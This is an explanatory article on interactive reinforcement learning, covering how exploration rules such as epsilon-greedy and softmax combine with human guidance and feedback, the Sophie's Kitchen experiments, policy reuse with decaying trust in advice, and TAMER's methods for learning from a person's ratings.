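# Combining human advice with exploration in interactive reinforcement learning

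## How does a learning agent explore, and where can a person's advice enter?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error, without being told the correct action. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts toward behaviour that brings more reward in the long run. Agents have learned to play games and control robots this way, but they learn slowly because they must try many poor actions to find the good ones.

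In interactive reinforcement learning, a person advises the agent while it learns. The adviser may suggest what to try next or comment on what the agent has just done. Many experiments instead use a simulated adviser, a program that gives advice with a set accuracy and frequency. What an adviser can add depends on how the agent explores without advice.

### States, actions and values

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, a survey by Najar and Chetouani (2020), lists its five parts: a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor, γ. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. For a robot in a maze, the state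 might be the square it stands on, the actions might be moves left, right, up and down, and the reward might be 10 for reaching the exit and 0 for everything else.

The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if the next action earns it, 9 if it comes one step later, and 8.1 a step after that. With γ = 0, the agent considers only the reward from its next action.

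The agent's behaviour is its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its action value Q(s,a) is its estimate of the total discounted reward it will collect after taking action a in state s. Early on these estimates are little more than guesses (designers often start them all at zero), and much of learning consists of correcting them. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, makes one correction after every step:

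Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the new state. The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The term in brackets is the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and what the agent had expected.

Suppose an agent is in a state where it estimates the value of going left at 2, right at 1, and up and down at 0. An adviser knows that right is the best action, but the agent does not. The agent happens to go right, receives no immediate reward, and arrives in a state where the best action has an estimated value of 5. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the step was worth 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which is 3.5 more than the agent's estimate. The agent adds half of the difference, so after one try its estimate for right is 1 + 0.5 × 3.5 = 2.75, which is higher than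 its estimate for left.

In the bracket, Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, while SARSA, the other standard method, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, even if it is a poor exploratory choice. Q-learning is therefore an off-policy method, meaning that it learns the value of a policy that always takes the highest-valued action while a different policy picks the agent's actions.

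### Why the agent must explore, and two ways to do it

Before that lucky step to the right, the values are 2, 1, 0 and 0. A greedy agent, which always takes the highest-valued action, would keep going left as long as the reward was roughly what it expected, so it would never discover that its estimate for right was inaccurate. Greedy learners often get stuck this way. In one textbook test on 2,000 random problems with ten actions each, a greedy learner found the best action in only about a third of them. In the rest, its first samples of the best action had given low rewards, and it never tried that action again. The proof that Q-learning reaches the optimal values assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

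The agent loses reward by exploring, though, because most actions that look worse are worse. The simplest compromise is epsilon-greedy. With a small probability ε the agent picks at random from all available actions, and with probability 1 − ε it takes the highest-valued one. At ε = 0.1, left has a probability of 0.9 + 0.1/4 = 0.925 in the example state and each of the other actions has 0.025, so the agent tries right about once in 40 visits.

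*Exploration and Exploitation*, a section of an online AI textbook, points to a weakness in this rule: apart from the best action, it treats all actions alike. Right, with a value of 1, gets no more tries than up or down. Softmax, also called Boltzmann exploration, spreads the tries according to the values:

π(s,a) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/τ)

The sum runs over all actions b in the state, and τ is the temperature. At temperature 1, the four exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 12.11, gives the probabilities.

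| Rule | Left | Right | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.925 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.5 | 0.853 | 0.115 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 0.610 | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Softmax, temperature 5 | 0.317 | 0.259 | 0.212 | 0.212 |

A low temperature makes the agent nearly greedy and a high one makes it nearly random. What counts as low or high depends on the scale of the values, because the action probabilities depend only on the gaps between values divided by τ. If every value were ten times as large, a temperature of 1 would behave as 0.1 does now.

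The choice of exploration rule can matter a good deal. *Action Selection Methods in a Robotic Reinforcement Learning Scenario* (Cruz, Wüppen and colleagues, 2018) compared several rules on a simulated robot that had to clean a table. The robot had seven actions, needed at least 15 steps in a workable order, and failed at once if it tried to wipe the spot where a goblet stood. A perfect run earned 0.86, which is 1 for finishing minus 0.01 for each of the 14 earlier steps. The researchers trained 20 agents at each setting for 1,000 episodes, or complete attempts. Epsilon-greedy agents never averaged more than about 0.7 with Q-learning and 0.6 with SARSA. Softmax agents with a well-chosen temperature came close to 0.86 after about 350 episodes. A hybrid that used softmax to explore, and explored more in states whose values were still changing, reached the same level in about 300 episodes or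 slightly fewer.

Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring. The team counted reward during training, and an epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 has only about a one-in-five chance of completing 15 steps without a random draw. The best softmax temperatures, 0.001 and 0.0001, are very low, which suits a task in which a wasted step reduced the reward by only 0.01. At a temperature of 0.001, a difference of 0.01 between the values of two actions makes the agent about 22,000 times as likely to choose the better one.

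Both rules rely only on the agent's own estimates, which are wrong in the example state, and no tuning removes this limit. Lowering the softmax temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes the agent follow its estimates more closely, so it tries right on about one visit in nine instead of nearly one in four. Raising the temperature to 5 makes it try right slightly more often, but it then wastes 42 percent of its visits on up and down. The problem is worse in long tasks. If success takes five such choices in a row, softmax at temperature 1 makes all five correctly about once in 1,750 runs, and epsilon-greedy at ε = 0.1 about once in 100 million. An adviser who knows that right is the correct action can give the agent the information it lacks.

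### From the advice taker to advice-taking learners

The idea of telling a machine things instead of leaving it to discover them predates Q-learning by three decades. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1959) proposed the "advice taker", a program whose behaviour people would improve by making statements to it in a formal language. He conceded that a machine could in principle learn anything by trying arbitrary behaviours, but he thought interesting behaviours were far too rare to find this way, which is an early form of the exploration problem. He wrote that for a program to learn something, it "must first be capable of being told it". According to Najar and Chetouani, Hayes-Roth and colleagues divided advice-taking into five steps around 1980: get the advice, translate it into an internal form, make it usable, add it to what the program knows, and judge its value. Their card-playing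 program, the first working advice taker, received concepts and rules of thumb as expressions in the programming language LISP. In 1992 Clouse and Utgoff brought live advice into reinforcement learning with a system that rewarded the learner for the actions its teacher proposed. In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) let an observer give advice at any time, as if-then rules and loops in a simple programming language. The system wrote this advice into the neural network that estimated the Q-values, where later learning could refine it. Good advice produced statistically significant gains in reward at whatever stage of training it was given, and more advice later produced further gains.

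### What an adviser can convey

Najar and Chetouani define advice as any teaching signal that a person can give without carrying out the task. This excludes demonstration, in which the person does the task and the agent learns from the recording. They distinguish general advice from contextual advice. General advice includes rules that a person writes before training starts, such as Hayes-Roth's LISP rules. The adviser doesn't have to watch the agent, but must foresee situations and know something about the robot's sensors. Contextual advice, such as a shout of "right!" at a junction, makes sense only in relation to the state where the person gives it. It is easier to give, but the agent has to work out which other states it applies to.

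Contextual advice about exploration comes in four main kinds, and the example state shows how they differ.

- Guidance comes before the action and narrows the choice to a few actions. The adviser might say "right or up", and these two then form the advised set.
- A single-action instruction is guidance with only one action left in the set: "go right".
- Evaluative feedback comes after the action and judges it. If the agent has gone left, the adviser says "wrong". This rules out left and leaves three candidates.
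- Corrective feedback also comes afterwards, but it names the action that the agent should have taken: "you should have gone right".

Evaluative feedback can be a number between −1 and 1, a press of one of two buttons, a word of praise, or a ranking of two recorded attempts at a task. People have instructed robots through speech, gestures and the electrical activity of their muscles. The designer usually fixes the meaning of each signal in advance, although some systems learn it as they go.

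Authors use "advice" and "feedback" loosely, which makes the literature harder to read. Some count evaluative feedback as a type of advice, while others contrast the two. "Feedback" alone may mean a judgement in one paper and a correction in another.

In *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) argue that treating an adviser as part of the environment, whose words the agent must learn to respond to as it learns to respond to walls, would handicap the agent for no reason. If the meanings of "left" and "right" are built in, the agent does not have to discover them by trial and error. They compare two people and a bush of poisonous berries. One person eats the berries and falls ill. The other has been warned by a friend, which helps only if they understand the warning straight away.

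### Four points of entry

Advice has to change something inside the agent, or at least its next action. An agent such as a Q-learner turns rewards into values, values into a policy, and the policy into a decision. Najar and Chetouani classify methods for using advice by the stage at which the advice enters.

When advice enters through the reward, the system adds the person's judgement to the environment's reward: R′ = R + Rʰ, where Rʰ is the human part. The adviser in the example might press a button worth +1 each time the agent goes right. Because Q-learning passes rewards back to earlier states, the bonus also raises the value of the actions that led to this state. Designers can also add rewards without a live adviser. Bignold and colleagues describe an agent that learned more quickly to ride a bicycle to a goal because its designers gave it extra reward for heading that way. The known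 danger of such reward shaping is a "positive circuit", in which the agent keeps repeating a loop that earns the bonus and never finishes the task.

At the value, the advice changes Q itself. One method first learns a function Ĥ(s,a) that predicts how the adviser would rate each action, and then adds it in:

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + β Ĥ(s,a)

The weight β shrinks over time. If β is still 1, and Ĥ is +1 for right, −1 for left and 0 for the other actions, the example values change from 2, 1, 0, 0 to 1, 2, 0, 0, and even a greedy agent now goes right. But Q reflects how far away the goal is, through the discount factor, as well as which actions are preferred. Praise such as "good!" contains no information about that distance, so mixing it into Q can keep the values from converging to the correct ones.

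Advice that enters at the policy changes the agent's action probabilities directly. Policy shaping, for instance, turns a person's "right" and "wrong" judgements into a second set of probabilities and combines them with the agent's own.

The last place advice can enter is the decision, where it affects only the agent's current action and does not directly change the rewards, the stored values or the policy. The adviser says "go right", the agent goes right, and the ordinary Q-learning update raises the value of right to 2.75 as before. Najar and Chetouani call this decision biasing and consider it the simplest way to use advice. The agent learns from the result of the move rather than from the advice itself, so if the adviser had sent it down a blind alley, the same update would have lowered the value of that move.

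These entry points are less distinct than their names suggest. An agent can compute the sum Q + βĤ and store it, which is value shaping, or use the sum only to pick the next action and leave Q unchanged. Najar and Chetouani classify the second version as policy shaping because it relies on a learned model of the adviser, whereas decision biasing uses the advice directly. Bignold and colleagues use a coarser scheme, sufficient for many purposes, with three entry points: the reward, the agent's internal processing and action selection.

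Where advice enters seems to affect results. Najar and Chetouani cite a 2012 comparison by Knox and Stone of several ways to combine human ratings with a reward function. The methods that acted most directly on the choice of action did best, and those that interfered most with the updates to Q did worst, which fits the point about distance to the goal. However, the comparison covered only evaluative feedback, and researchers have mostly tested each method with the one kind of advice they built it for. In principle, the kind of advice and where it enters are independent, since an instruction can enter as a bonus reward and a judgement can bias a single decision.

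### From autonomous exploration to human control

Kinds of advice also differ in how much of the learning they leave to the agent. Najar and Chetouani arrange them on a scale from autonomous exploration to human control.

An agent at the autonomous end needs no human attention, but someone has to design its reward function well, and it may get into danger while exploring. Evaluative feedback comes next. The agent must still find the right action by itself, but it can stop searching in that state once it is told the action is correct. Corrective feedback shortens the search because the agent needs to make only one mistake before it learns the alternative. Guidance and then instructions follow, and the person gives both before the agent makes a mistake. Demonstration is at the far end, where the person decides how the agent moves as well as what it learns. A takeover, in which a person controls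 the agent directly for a time during training, also belongs near this end.

The order rests on reasoning about information and control, and nobody has measured it. The two can also conflict. "You should have gone right" gives the agent more information about the best action than "right or up" does, yet corrective feedback ranks below guidance because it arrives too late to prevent the error. This delay hardly matters for a simulated agent that can repeat the state a thousand times, but it might matter more than anything else for a robot beside a staircase.

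More control also means more work for the person. Demonstrating a task takes continuous attention, while instructions can be occasional, and people who cannot operate a robot's joints may still be able to tell it what to do. But instructions take time to give, so they don't suit fast-moving tasks well. People also don't always use a channel as its designer intended. When Thomaz and Breazeal let people train an agent with rewards alone, in experiments that included a simulated kitchen called Sophie's Kitchen, the trainers also used the reward button to hint at what the agent should do next. The agent treated these hints as feedback on what it had just done, so it learned less well. It learned significantly better when trainers had a separate channel for guidance.

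## How does the agent choose among the actions a person advises?

A designer has to decide how strictly the agent should follow a person's advice about what to try next. The simplest rules are all forms of decision biasing, and they differ in how much weight they give to the advice and to the agent's own value estimates.

### Rules for a single decision

The simplest rule is to always obey, so if the adviser says "right", the agent goes right with probability 1. In the example state, where the values are 2 for left, 1 for right and 0 for up and down, obeying once can be enough to make right the agent's most likely choice without further advice. The update raises the value of right to 2.75, and softmax at temperature 1 then picks right with probability 0.625, up from 0.225.

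That works only because the agent already rates the next state at 5. Early in training it usually has no such estimate. If the values in the next state are all still 0, the same correct move lowers the value of moving right from 1 to 0.5, and the agent becomes less likely to repeat it without advice. Q-learning passes a reward back one state per update, so in a new maze the agent may have to follow a good route several times before the reward affects the values at the first junction. Obedience therefore suits an adviser who is nearly always right and is willing to repeat the same advice many times.

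If the adviser names several actions, the agent can choose among them at random. For an agent that can move in four directions, the advice "right or up" gives each of those actions a probability of 0.5 and the other two 0. The agent ignores its own value estimates, which matters little while they are mostly guesses. The adviser can help without knowing which action is best, as long as the short list includes it. If the list leaves it out, the agent cannot try it while the advice applies.

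Alternatively, the agent can apply softmax to the advised actions only, so that the sum in the denominator excludes all other actions. At temperature 1, the exponentials for right and up are 2.72 and 1, which gives probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. The ratio between these probabilities is the same as without advice, but the agent no longer chooses left or down.

Softmax beats the random choice here because the agent ranks right above up. If the adviser had said "left or right", the same formula would have given left a probability of 0.731 and right 0.269, only slightly more than the 0.225 right had with no advice. A random choice, which is equivalent to softmax at a very high temperature, would have given right 0.5. So softmax within the advised set beats a random choice only if the agent ranks those actions roughly correctly, which is more likely late in training.

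The last option is to obey only some of the time. With probability ψ (the Greek letter psi) the agent does what the adviser says, and otherwise it explores as usual:

P(a) = ψ · [1 if a is the advised action, otherwise 0] + (1 − ψ) · π(s,a)

If ψ = 0.8, the adviser recommends right, and the agent's usual rule is softmax at temperature 1, the agent chooses right with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.225 = 0.845. (With epsilon-greedy at ε = 0.1, the probability would be 0.805.) The rule helps when the adviser is mistaken. If the adviser keeps saying "down", an agent that always follows advice never tries right in that state, but this one still does so with probability 0.045, or about once in 22 visits. The designer has to pick ψ in advance, and the rule doesn't check whether the adviser is reliable enough to justify that value. Control sharing has the same form but takes its recommendation from a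 learned model of the person's ratings.

| Rule | Advice | Left | Right | Up | Down | Right five times running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no advice | none | 0.610 | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.06% |
| Obedience | "right" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Random within the set | "right or up" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3% |
| Softmax within the set | "right or up" | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | 21% |
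| Obedience with ψ = 0.8 | "right" | 0.122 | 0.845 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 43% |

The last column gives the chance of getting through five such choices in a row, with the same advice each time. Even with the weakest rule in the table, success is about 55 times as likely as it is with softmax and no advice. The rows don't compare the rules fairly, because the advice "right" contains more information than "right or up".

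All of this assumes a short list of actions. When the action is a number, such as a steering angle, the agent can combine its own action with the advised one instead of choosing between them. Najar and Chetouani describe a 2004 system by Rosenstein and colleagues in which the robot executed k times its own exploratory action plus 1 − k times the supervisor's. If the supervisor advises 10 degrees to the right, the agent's own action is 20 degrees to the left and k is 0.25, the robot steers 2.5 degrees to the right. Averaging can fail when the two actions would pass an obstacle on opposite sides, because the compromise may steer the robot into it.

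### Sophie's Kitchen: what people do with a reward button

In the experiments that made "guidance" a common term in this field, the agent chose at random among the advised actions. The experiments began with a study in which people gave guidance even though they had no dedicated channel for it.

Sophie's Kitchen is a computer game in which a simulated robot, Sophie, learns to bake a cake by Q-learning. Sophie can turn left or right, pick things up, put them down, and use one object on another. To bake the cake, she has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. One successful sequence takes 28 actions. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, count as disasters, which give a reward of −1 and end the attempt.

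*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) reports the first study, in which 18 people trained Sophie with a mouse. They dragged up to send a positive reward and down to send a negative one, on a scale from −1 to 1. They could also click on an object to show that a message was about it. The instructions said that these messages were feedback and that players could not tell Sophie what to do. The learning algorithm ignored the choice of object, which the researchers had included only to see how people would use it.

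Many players used object rewards to suggest what Sophie should do next. Eight of the 18 gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object she had last used. *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz's (2006) doctoral thesis covering the whole project, reports that when Sophie was facing the shelf, 15 of the 18 players rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on it. Sophie had not yet done anything with the object, so the reward most likely meant "pick this up".

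The figure of 15 probably overstates how many people habitually guided the agent, since it appears to count anyone who guided it at all. In interviews, some players said they meant the object rewards as pointers, but others said they never understood what these rewards were for. Players also used the object rewards less over the session as they noticed that the rewards made no difference. Even so, such hints mislead the algorithm, which may credit a reward meant for the bowl to a useless turn to the left.

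The rewards were also skewed, with 69.8% positive on average. Thomaz and colleagues first attributed this to Sophie improving, but most players gave mostly positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still making many mistakes. Some players said they thought encouragement would work better. The researchers also suggested that players stopped giving negative rewards because Sophie did not visibly react to them. Seventeen of the 18 players still taught Sophie the task. A software error on the first day interrupted four sessions, so some analyses cover only 13 players.

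### Sophie's Kitchen with a guidance channel

Thomaz and Breazeal then gave players a way to tell Sophie "pay attention to this", which they had already been trying to do. Players right-clicked an object to draw a yellow square on it. Sophie waited 1.5 seconds before each action. If the player drew a square in that time, Sophie chose at random among the available actions that involved the object. Otherwise it chose in its usual way. The player could still give a reward after the action, and the Q-learning update stayed the same.

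How much a square narrows the choice depends on the state. Sophie can hold only one object at a time and can use only the object it is holding. When it faces the shelf with empty hands, the only thing it can do with the bowl is pick it up, so a square on the bowl amounts to a direct instruction. When it stands at the table holding the flour, with the bowl in front of it, a square on the flour leaves two options, putting the flour down or using it on the bowl. The player can give this advice by pointing at things, without knowing the list of actions.

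Thomaz tested the channel in two ways. In the expert sessions, she trained 20 agents herself, ten with guidance and ten without, on a shortened task that left out the stirring step. She gave one reward after every action in both conditions, and in the guided one she also pointed at every opportunity. She also compared the results of 11 ordinary players who trained Sophie with guidance and feedback with those of 17 who had played with feedback only.

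| Mean per agent | Expert, no guidance | Expert, guidance | Players, no guidance | Players, guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 6.4 | 4.5 | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions | 151.5 | 92.6 | 816 | 368 |
| Failed attempts | 4.4 | 2.3 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Failures before the first success | 4.2 | 2.3 | 18.7 | 11.0 |
| Different states visited | 43.5 | 25.9 | 124 | 63 |

Every difference was statistically significant at about the 1% level, though the tests were one-tailed, which means they counted only evidence in the expected direction. Sophie also spent 72% of its time in states on reasonably direct routes to a cake with guidance, compared with 60% without it.

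The player comparison has weaknesses. It rests on 28 people, and assignment was not random because the unguided group consisted of earlier players. The interfaces also differed in more than the yellow square, because the guided players no longer had the object rewards that had confused some of the first group. The expert sessions avoid these problems, but the trainer had designed the method and knew which condition she was in. Thomaz presents these sessions as a best case. Both comparisons show broadly similar percentage gains, so a real effect is likely, but its size is much less certain.

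The number of attempts is the hardest figure to interpret. Guided players needed about 14 fewer attempts, but only about seven of those were failures. Players decided for themselves when Sophie had learned enough, so some of the reduction may reflect when they chose to stop. Failures before the first success are a cleaner measure, and they fell by 41%. None of these figures includes time. At 1.5 seconds per action, waiting for guidance adds about nine minutes over 368 actions.

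Anyone repeating the experiment also has to guess how Sophie chose actions without guidance, because the text and pseudocode differ. In the text, it chose at random among the actions whose values were within a set bound of the highest. In the pseudocode, it chooses at random among all actions, weighted by their values. In the example state, with a bound of 0.5, an agent that follows the text always goes left, while one that weights actions in proportion to their values goes right a third of the time. Proportional weighting would not work in the kitchen, where each ordinary step gives a reward of −0.04 and many values must be negative. The discrepancy matters because the benefit of guidance depends on how well the agent explores without it.

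A follow-up used negative rewards to guide the agent's next action as well as to evaluate its last one. After a reward below −0.25, Sophie undid its last action if it could, for example by putting down what it had just picked up. Thomaz tested this with 97 online players on a shorter version of the task, randomly assigning them to train Sophie with or without the undo behavior. Random assignment makes this a stronger test than the comparison of guided and unguided players. With the undo behavior, failures fell from 6.9 to 4.4 per agent and the number of states visited from 48 to 42. The total number of actions fell from 256 to 224, but not significantly.

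### Letting the influence of advice fade

Sophie followed a player's advice even when the player put the yellow square on the wrong object. Such a mistake does little harm when a person gives each piece of advice afresh, because the person can correct it the next time the agent reaches that state. It is dangerous when the agent remembers the advice and reapplies it without being told again, because an agent that always obeys a stored mistake never finds the better action. Remembering is still useful, since the agent often has to follow good advice several times before its learned values favor the advised action.

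The usual approach is to reduce ψ gradually. This technique comes from work on a different problem, in which an agent that has learned one task starts on a similar one. In *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2006), Fernández and Veloso proposed using the old policy as a source of suggestions. At each step, the agent follows the old policy with probability ψ, and otherwise follows the new policy it is learning, with some random exploration. It multiplies ψ by a decay factor after each step and resets ψ to its initial value at the start of the next episode.

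In the experiments, ψ, the probability of following the old policy, started at 1 and was multiplied by 0.95 after each step. The agent always followed the old policy on the first step of an episode, about half the time by step 14, and about 8% of the time by step 50. On the remaining steps, the chance of a random action was also ψ. So when ψ reached 0.5, the agent followed the old policy on half of its steps, acted at random on a quarter and took its own best action on a quarter. The old policy brings the agent near the goal, and the agent has to find the rest of the way itself. The learning method has to be off-policy, as Q-learning is.

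The benefit depends on the quality of the suggestions. In the test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal in an office of 24 by 21 squares within 100 steps, for a reward of 1 discounted by 0.95 per step. When the suggestions came from an old policy whose goal was in the same room as the new one, the average discounted reward passed 0.15 within 100 episodes and settled around 0.2, equivalent to reaching the goal in about 31 steps every time. When the old policy led somewhere quite different, the average stayed below 0.05, worse than learning from scratch. That average includes the training steps on which the robot followed the unhelpful policy, so it doesn't show that the policy the robot learned was equally poor.

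Fernández and Veloso also studied an agent that has several old policies and does not know which will be useful. The agent keeps a running average of the reward it earns when it reuses each policy, and picks one for the next episode by softmax over those averages, with its own new policy among the candidates. The same method could let an agent with several advisers gradually favor those whose advice earns more reward.

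The agent can also take back control without a fixed schedule. Najar and Chetouani describe a method by Pradyot and colleagues in which the agent chooses between its own policy and a learned model of the person's instructions, following whichever is more decisive. It scores each by subtracting the second-highest action probability from the highest. In the example state, the agent's softmax policy at temperature 1 scores 0.610 − 0.225 = 0.385. If the model of the person's instructions gives right a probability of 0.9 and no other action more than 0.05, it scores at least 0.85, so the agent goes right. The agent takes over wherever its own policy scores higher. However, the score doesn't measure whether the policy is correct, and a greedy agent with bad values would score very high.

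### Remembering what the adviser said

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, applied policy reuse to human advice. Their agent keeps a table of the action that the adviser recommended in each state, and this table plays the part of the old policy. At each step it chooses as follows:

- If the adviser recommends an action now, the agent takes it and stores it.
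- If the adviser is silent but the table has an entry for this state, the agent takes the stored action with probability 0.8 at first, and otherwise uses epsilon-greedy.
- If there is no entry, it uses epsilon-greedy.

The agent always follows fresh advice, because a person who has just spoken expects it to do so, but it follows remembered advice only some of the time. Suppose the adviser in the example state says "up" by mistake and then leaves. An agent without a memory would follow the mistaken advice once, while one that always obeys its memory would repeat it on every later visit. With the 0.8 rule and ε = 0.1, the agent chooses its own action on a fifth of those visits, and that share grows.

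The chance of a replay "decreases by 5%" each episode, which could mean two things. If the agent subtracts five percentage points each time, replays stop after 16 episodes. If it multiplies the chance by 0.95, the chance is still 35% after 16 episodes and about 6% after 50. Subtraction fits better with Bignold and colleagues' remark that the decay continues until the agent relies only on its own rule. Either way, the schedule differs from Fernández and Veloso's, in which the agent starts every episode with full trust in the suggestions and trusts them less at each step, so suggestions for later steps have little effect. Bignold and colleagues' agent trusts advice for every state equally within an episode, but trusts it less from one episode to the next. It may therefore never replay advice that arrives late in training.

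The designers fade out all advice because the agent cannot tell good advice from bad. Bignold and colleagues point out that judging whether advice is accurate would require the full solution to the task, which would leave nothing to learn. The agent should have absorbed the benefit of good advice into its own values by the time the advice fades, but this depends on the length of the task, which the fading schedule doesn't adjust for.

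A table helps only when the agent returns to exactly the same state. To make advice apply to more states, the same team let the adviser give rules, such as "if there is an obstacle on the left, turn right". People rarely foresee every exception, so the system uses a technique called ripple-down rules to collect exceptions as they come up. It shows the adviser the current state and the action the agent intends to take. If the adviser disagrees, it also shows the earlier state for which the adviser first recommended that action and lists what has changed. For example, if there is now an obstacle on the right as well, the adviser might say "slow down" and select the second obstacle as the reason. The system stores this as an exception to the first rule, which still applies everywhere else. The adviser compares only two states and never has to review the whole set of rules.

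Robots with continuous sensor readings hardly ever meet the same state twice, so the agent has to decide which states are similar enough to share advice. *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments* (2021) adds a model that generalises stored advice to similar states, and keeps the 80% chance of reuse, which again decays. The model may apply advice more widely than the adviser intended, for example by using "turn right", given for one corner, at a dozen others. *Broad-persistent Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022), which presents a later version of the method, reports that the model's accuracy greatly affects how fast the agent learns and whether it converges. The decay of ψ therefore has to guard against correct advice applied in the wrong states as well as the adviser's own mistakes.

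## How can "right" and "wrong" be turned into action choices?

Unlike guidance, a judgement such as "right" or "wrong" comes after the action it refers to, so the agent can use it only when it next chooses in that state or a similar one. By then it may have several judgements, some of them mistaken, as well as its own action values. Some methods learn to predict how the person would rate each action and add the predictions to the agent's rewards or values. Others treat the judgements as evidence and use them to calculate the probability that an action is best.

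### TAMER: predicting a person's ratings

The best-known method of prediction is TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone (2009) presented in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. The adviser watches the agent and presses one button to approve and another to disapprove. Several presses count as a stronger rating. TAMER assumes that a function H(s,a) lies behind these presses, giving the rating this person would give to action a in state s. Nobody can observe the whole function, so the agent fits a model of it, Ĥ(s,a), to the ratings it has received. This is ordinary supervised learning, with the state and action as the input and the rating as the label. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted rating:

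a = argmax Ĥ(s,a)

If Ĥ is +1 for moving right, −1 for moving left and 0 for moving up or down in the example state, a TAMER agent moves right. Because the model generalises, it can also rate actions in states where the adviser has never commented.

TAMER agents choose actions using only the rating they expect for the next action. They don't add up future ratings the way a Q-learner adds up rewards, because the person giving the ratings has already looked ahead. A chess program typically gets a reward of 0 until the game ends, and then has to work out which of its moves won or lost it. A person who says "bad move" has considered where the move leads and responds within seconds, so a human rating is closer to an action value than to a reward. Even this short delay is a problem in fast tasks. If the agent acts more than about once a second, it is unclear which action a button press refers to,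 so the original version of TAMER spread each rating over several recent steps.

TAMER agents at first learned Tetris and a driving task called Mountain Car much faster than agents that learned from the environment's reward, but many of the reward learners overtook them with more training. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) explain this by describing human ratings as flawed but much more informative than the environment's reward, which is flawless because it defines success. They therefore combined the two in a family of methods called TAMER+RL, in which the environment's reward still defines the task and Ĥ only helps the agent learn it.

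### Four ways to use the predictions

Knox and Stone tried eight combinations and kept four for further study. In each, a weight β sets how much the predicted ratings count. A prime marks a quantity that replaces the original one in the learning algorithm.

- **Reward shaping** adds the predicted rating to the reward: R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + β Ĥ(s,a).
- **Q augmentation** adds it to the action value, both when the agent chooses and when it updates: Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + β Ĥ(s,a).
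- **Action biasing** uses the same sum, Q(s,a) + β Ĥ(s,a), but only when the agent chooses. The update uses plain Q.
- **Control sharing** lets Ĥ pick the action some of the time: P(a = argmax Ĥ(s,a)) = min(β, 1). Otherwise the agent chooses in its usual way.

Control sharing is policy reuse with Ĥ in place of the old policy and β in place of ψ.

A greedy agent in the example state illustrates the differences. Left is worth 2 and right is worth 1, with β set to 1 and the same predicted ratings. As before, going right leads to a state whose best action is worth 5, and the adviser has not rated anything there.

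| Method | First choice | Stored value of right after one move right |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | left | 2.75 |
| Reward shaping | left | 3.25 |
| Q augmentation | right | 2.25 |
| Action biasing | right | 2.75 |
| Control sharing | right | 2.75 |

Under reward shaping, the agent still goes left because the advice has not yet changed any stored value. If the move goes as expected apart from the penalty of 1, the value of left falls from 2 to 1.5, still higher than that of right. Under Q augmentation, the agent goes right immediately, but the update compares the outcome, 4.5, with an inflated estimate of 2 instead of 1, so the stored value rises less than it should. Action biasing and control sharing change the choice, but the agent still learns the same value it would have learned alone.

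Action biasing and control sharing differ when β is small. At β = 0.4, action biasing scores left at 1.6 and right at 1.4, so the greedy agent always goes left. Control sharing still sends it right on 40% of visits. Under action biasing, the agent's own clear preference can outweigh a weak recommendation, whereas control sharing ignores the agent's values whenever it uses Ĥ to choose the action.

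### Mountain Car and Cart Pole

In Mountain Car, a car starts in the valley between two hills and must reach the top of one of them. Its engine is too weak to climb directly, so it has to roll back and forth to build up speed. It can accelerate in either direction or coast, and it loses 1 point per step until it arrives. Knox and Stone took two models from a group of 19 people who had trained TAMER agents, one from a trainer with middling results and one from the best trainer. They then ran SARSA(λ), a version of SARSA that spreads each correction over recent steps, for 500 episodes with each model's help. For reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing, they multiplied the weight by 0.98 after every episode, so it halved about every 34 episodes.

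Action biasing earned the most total reward with both models, followed by control sharing. The two worst of the eight methods did not make the final four. One gave the learner Ĥ as an extra input, and the other added the TAMER agent's preferred action as an extra option. Several combinations also ended at a level that SARSA(λ) alone did not reach even with twice the training time (1,000 episodes).

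These gains depended on the starting values. SARSA(λ) alone earned more over 500 episodes when values started at 0, which is optimistic in a task where every step loses a point. With advice, nearly every method did better when values started at about −120, roughly the score for a slow but successful trip. Values that start at 0 can only fall, so each time the agent follows good advice, the advised action looks worse than untried ones, much as it does for an obedient agent in a new maze.

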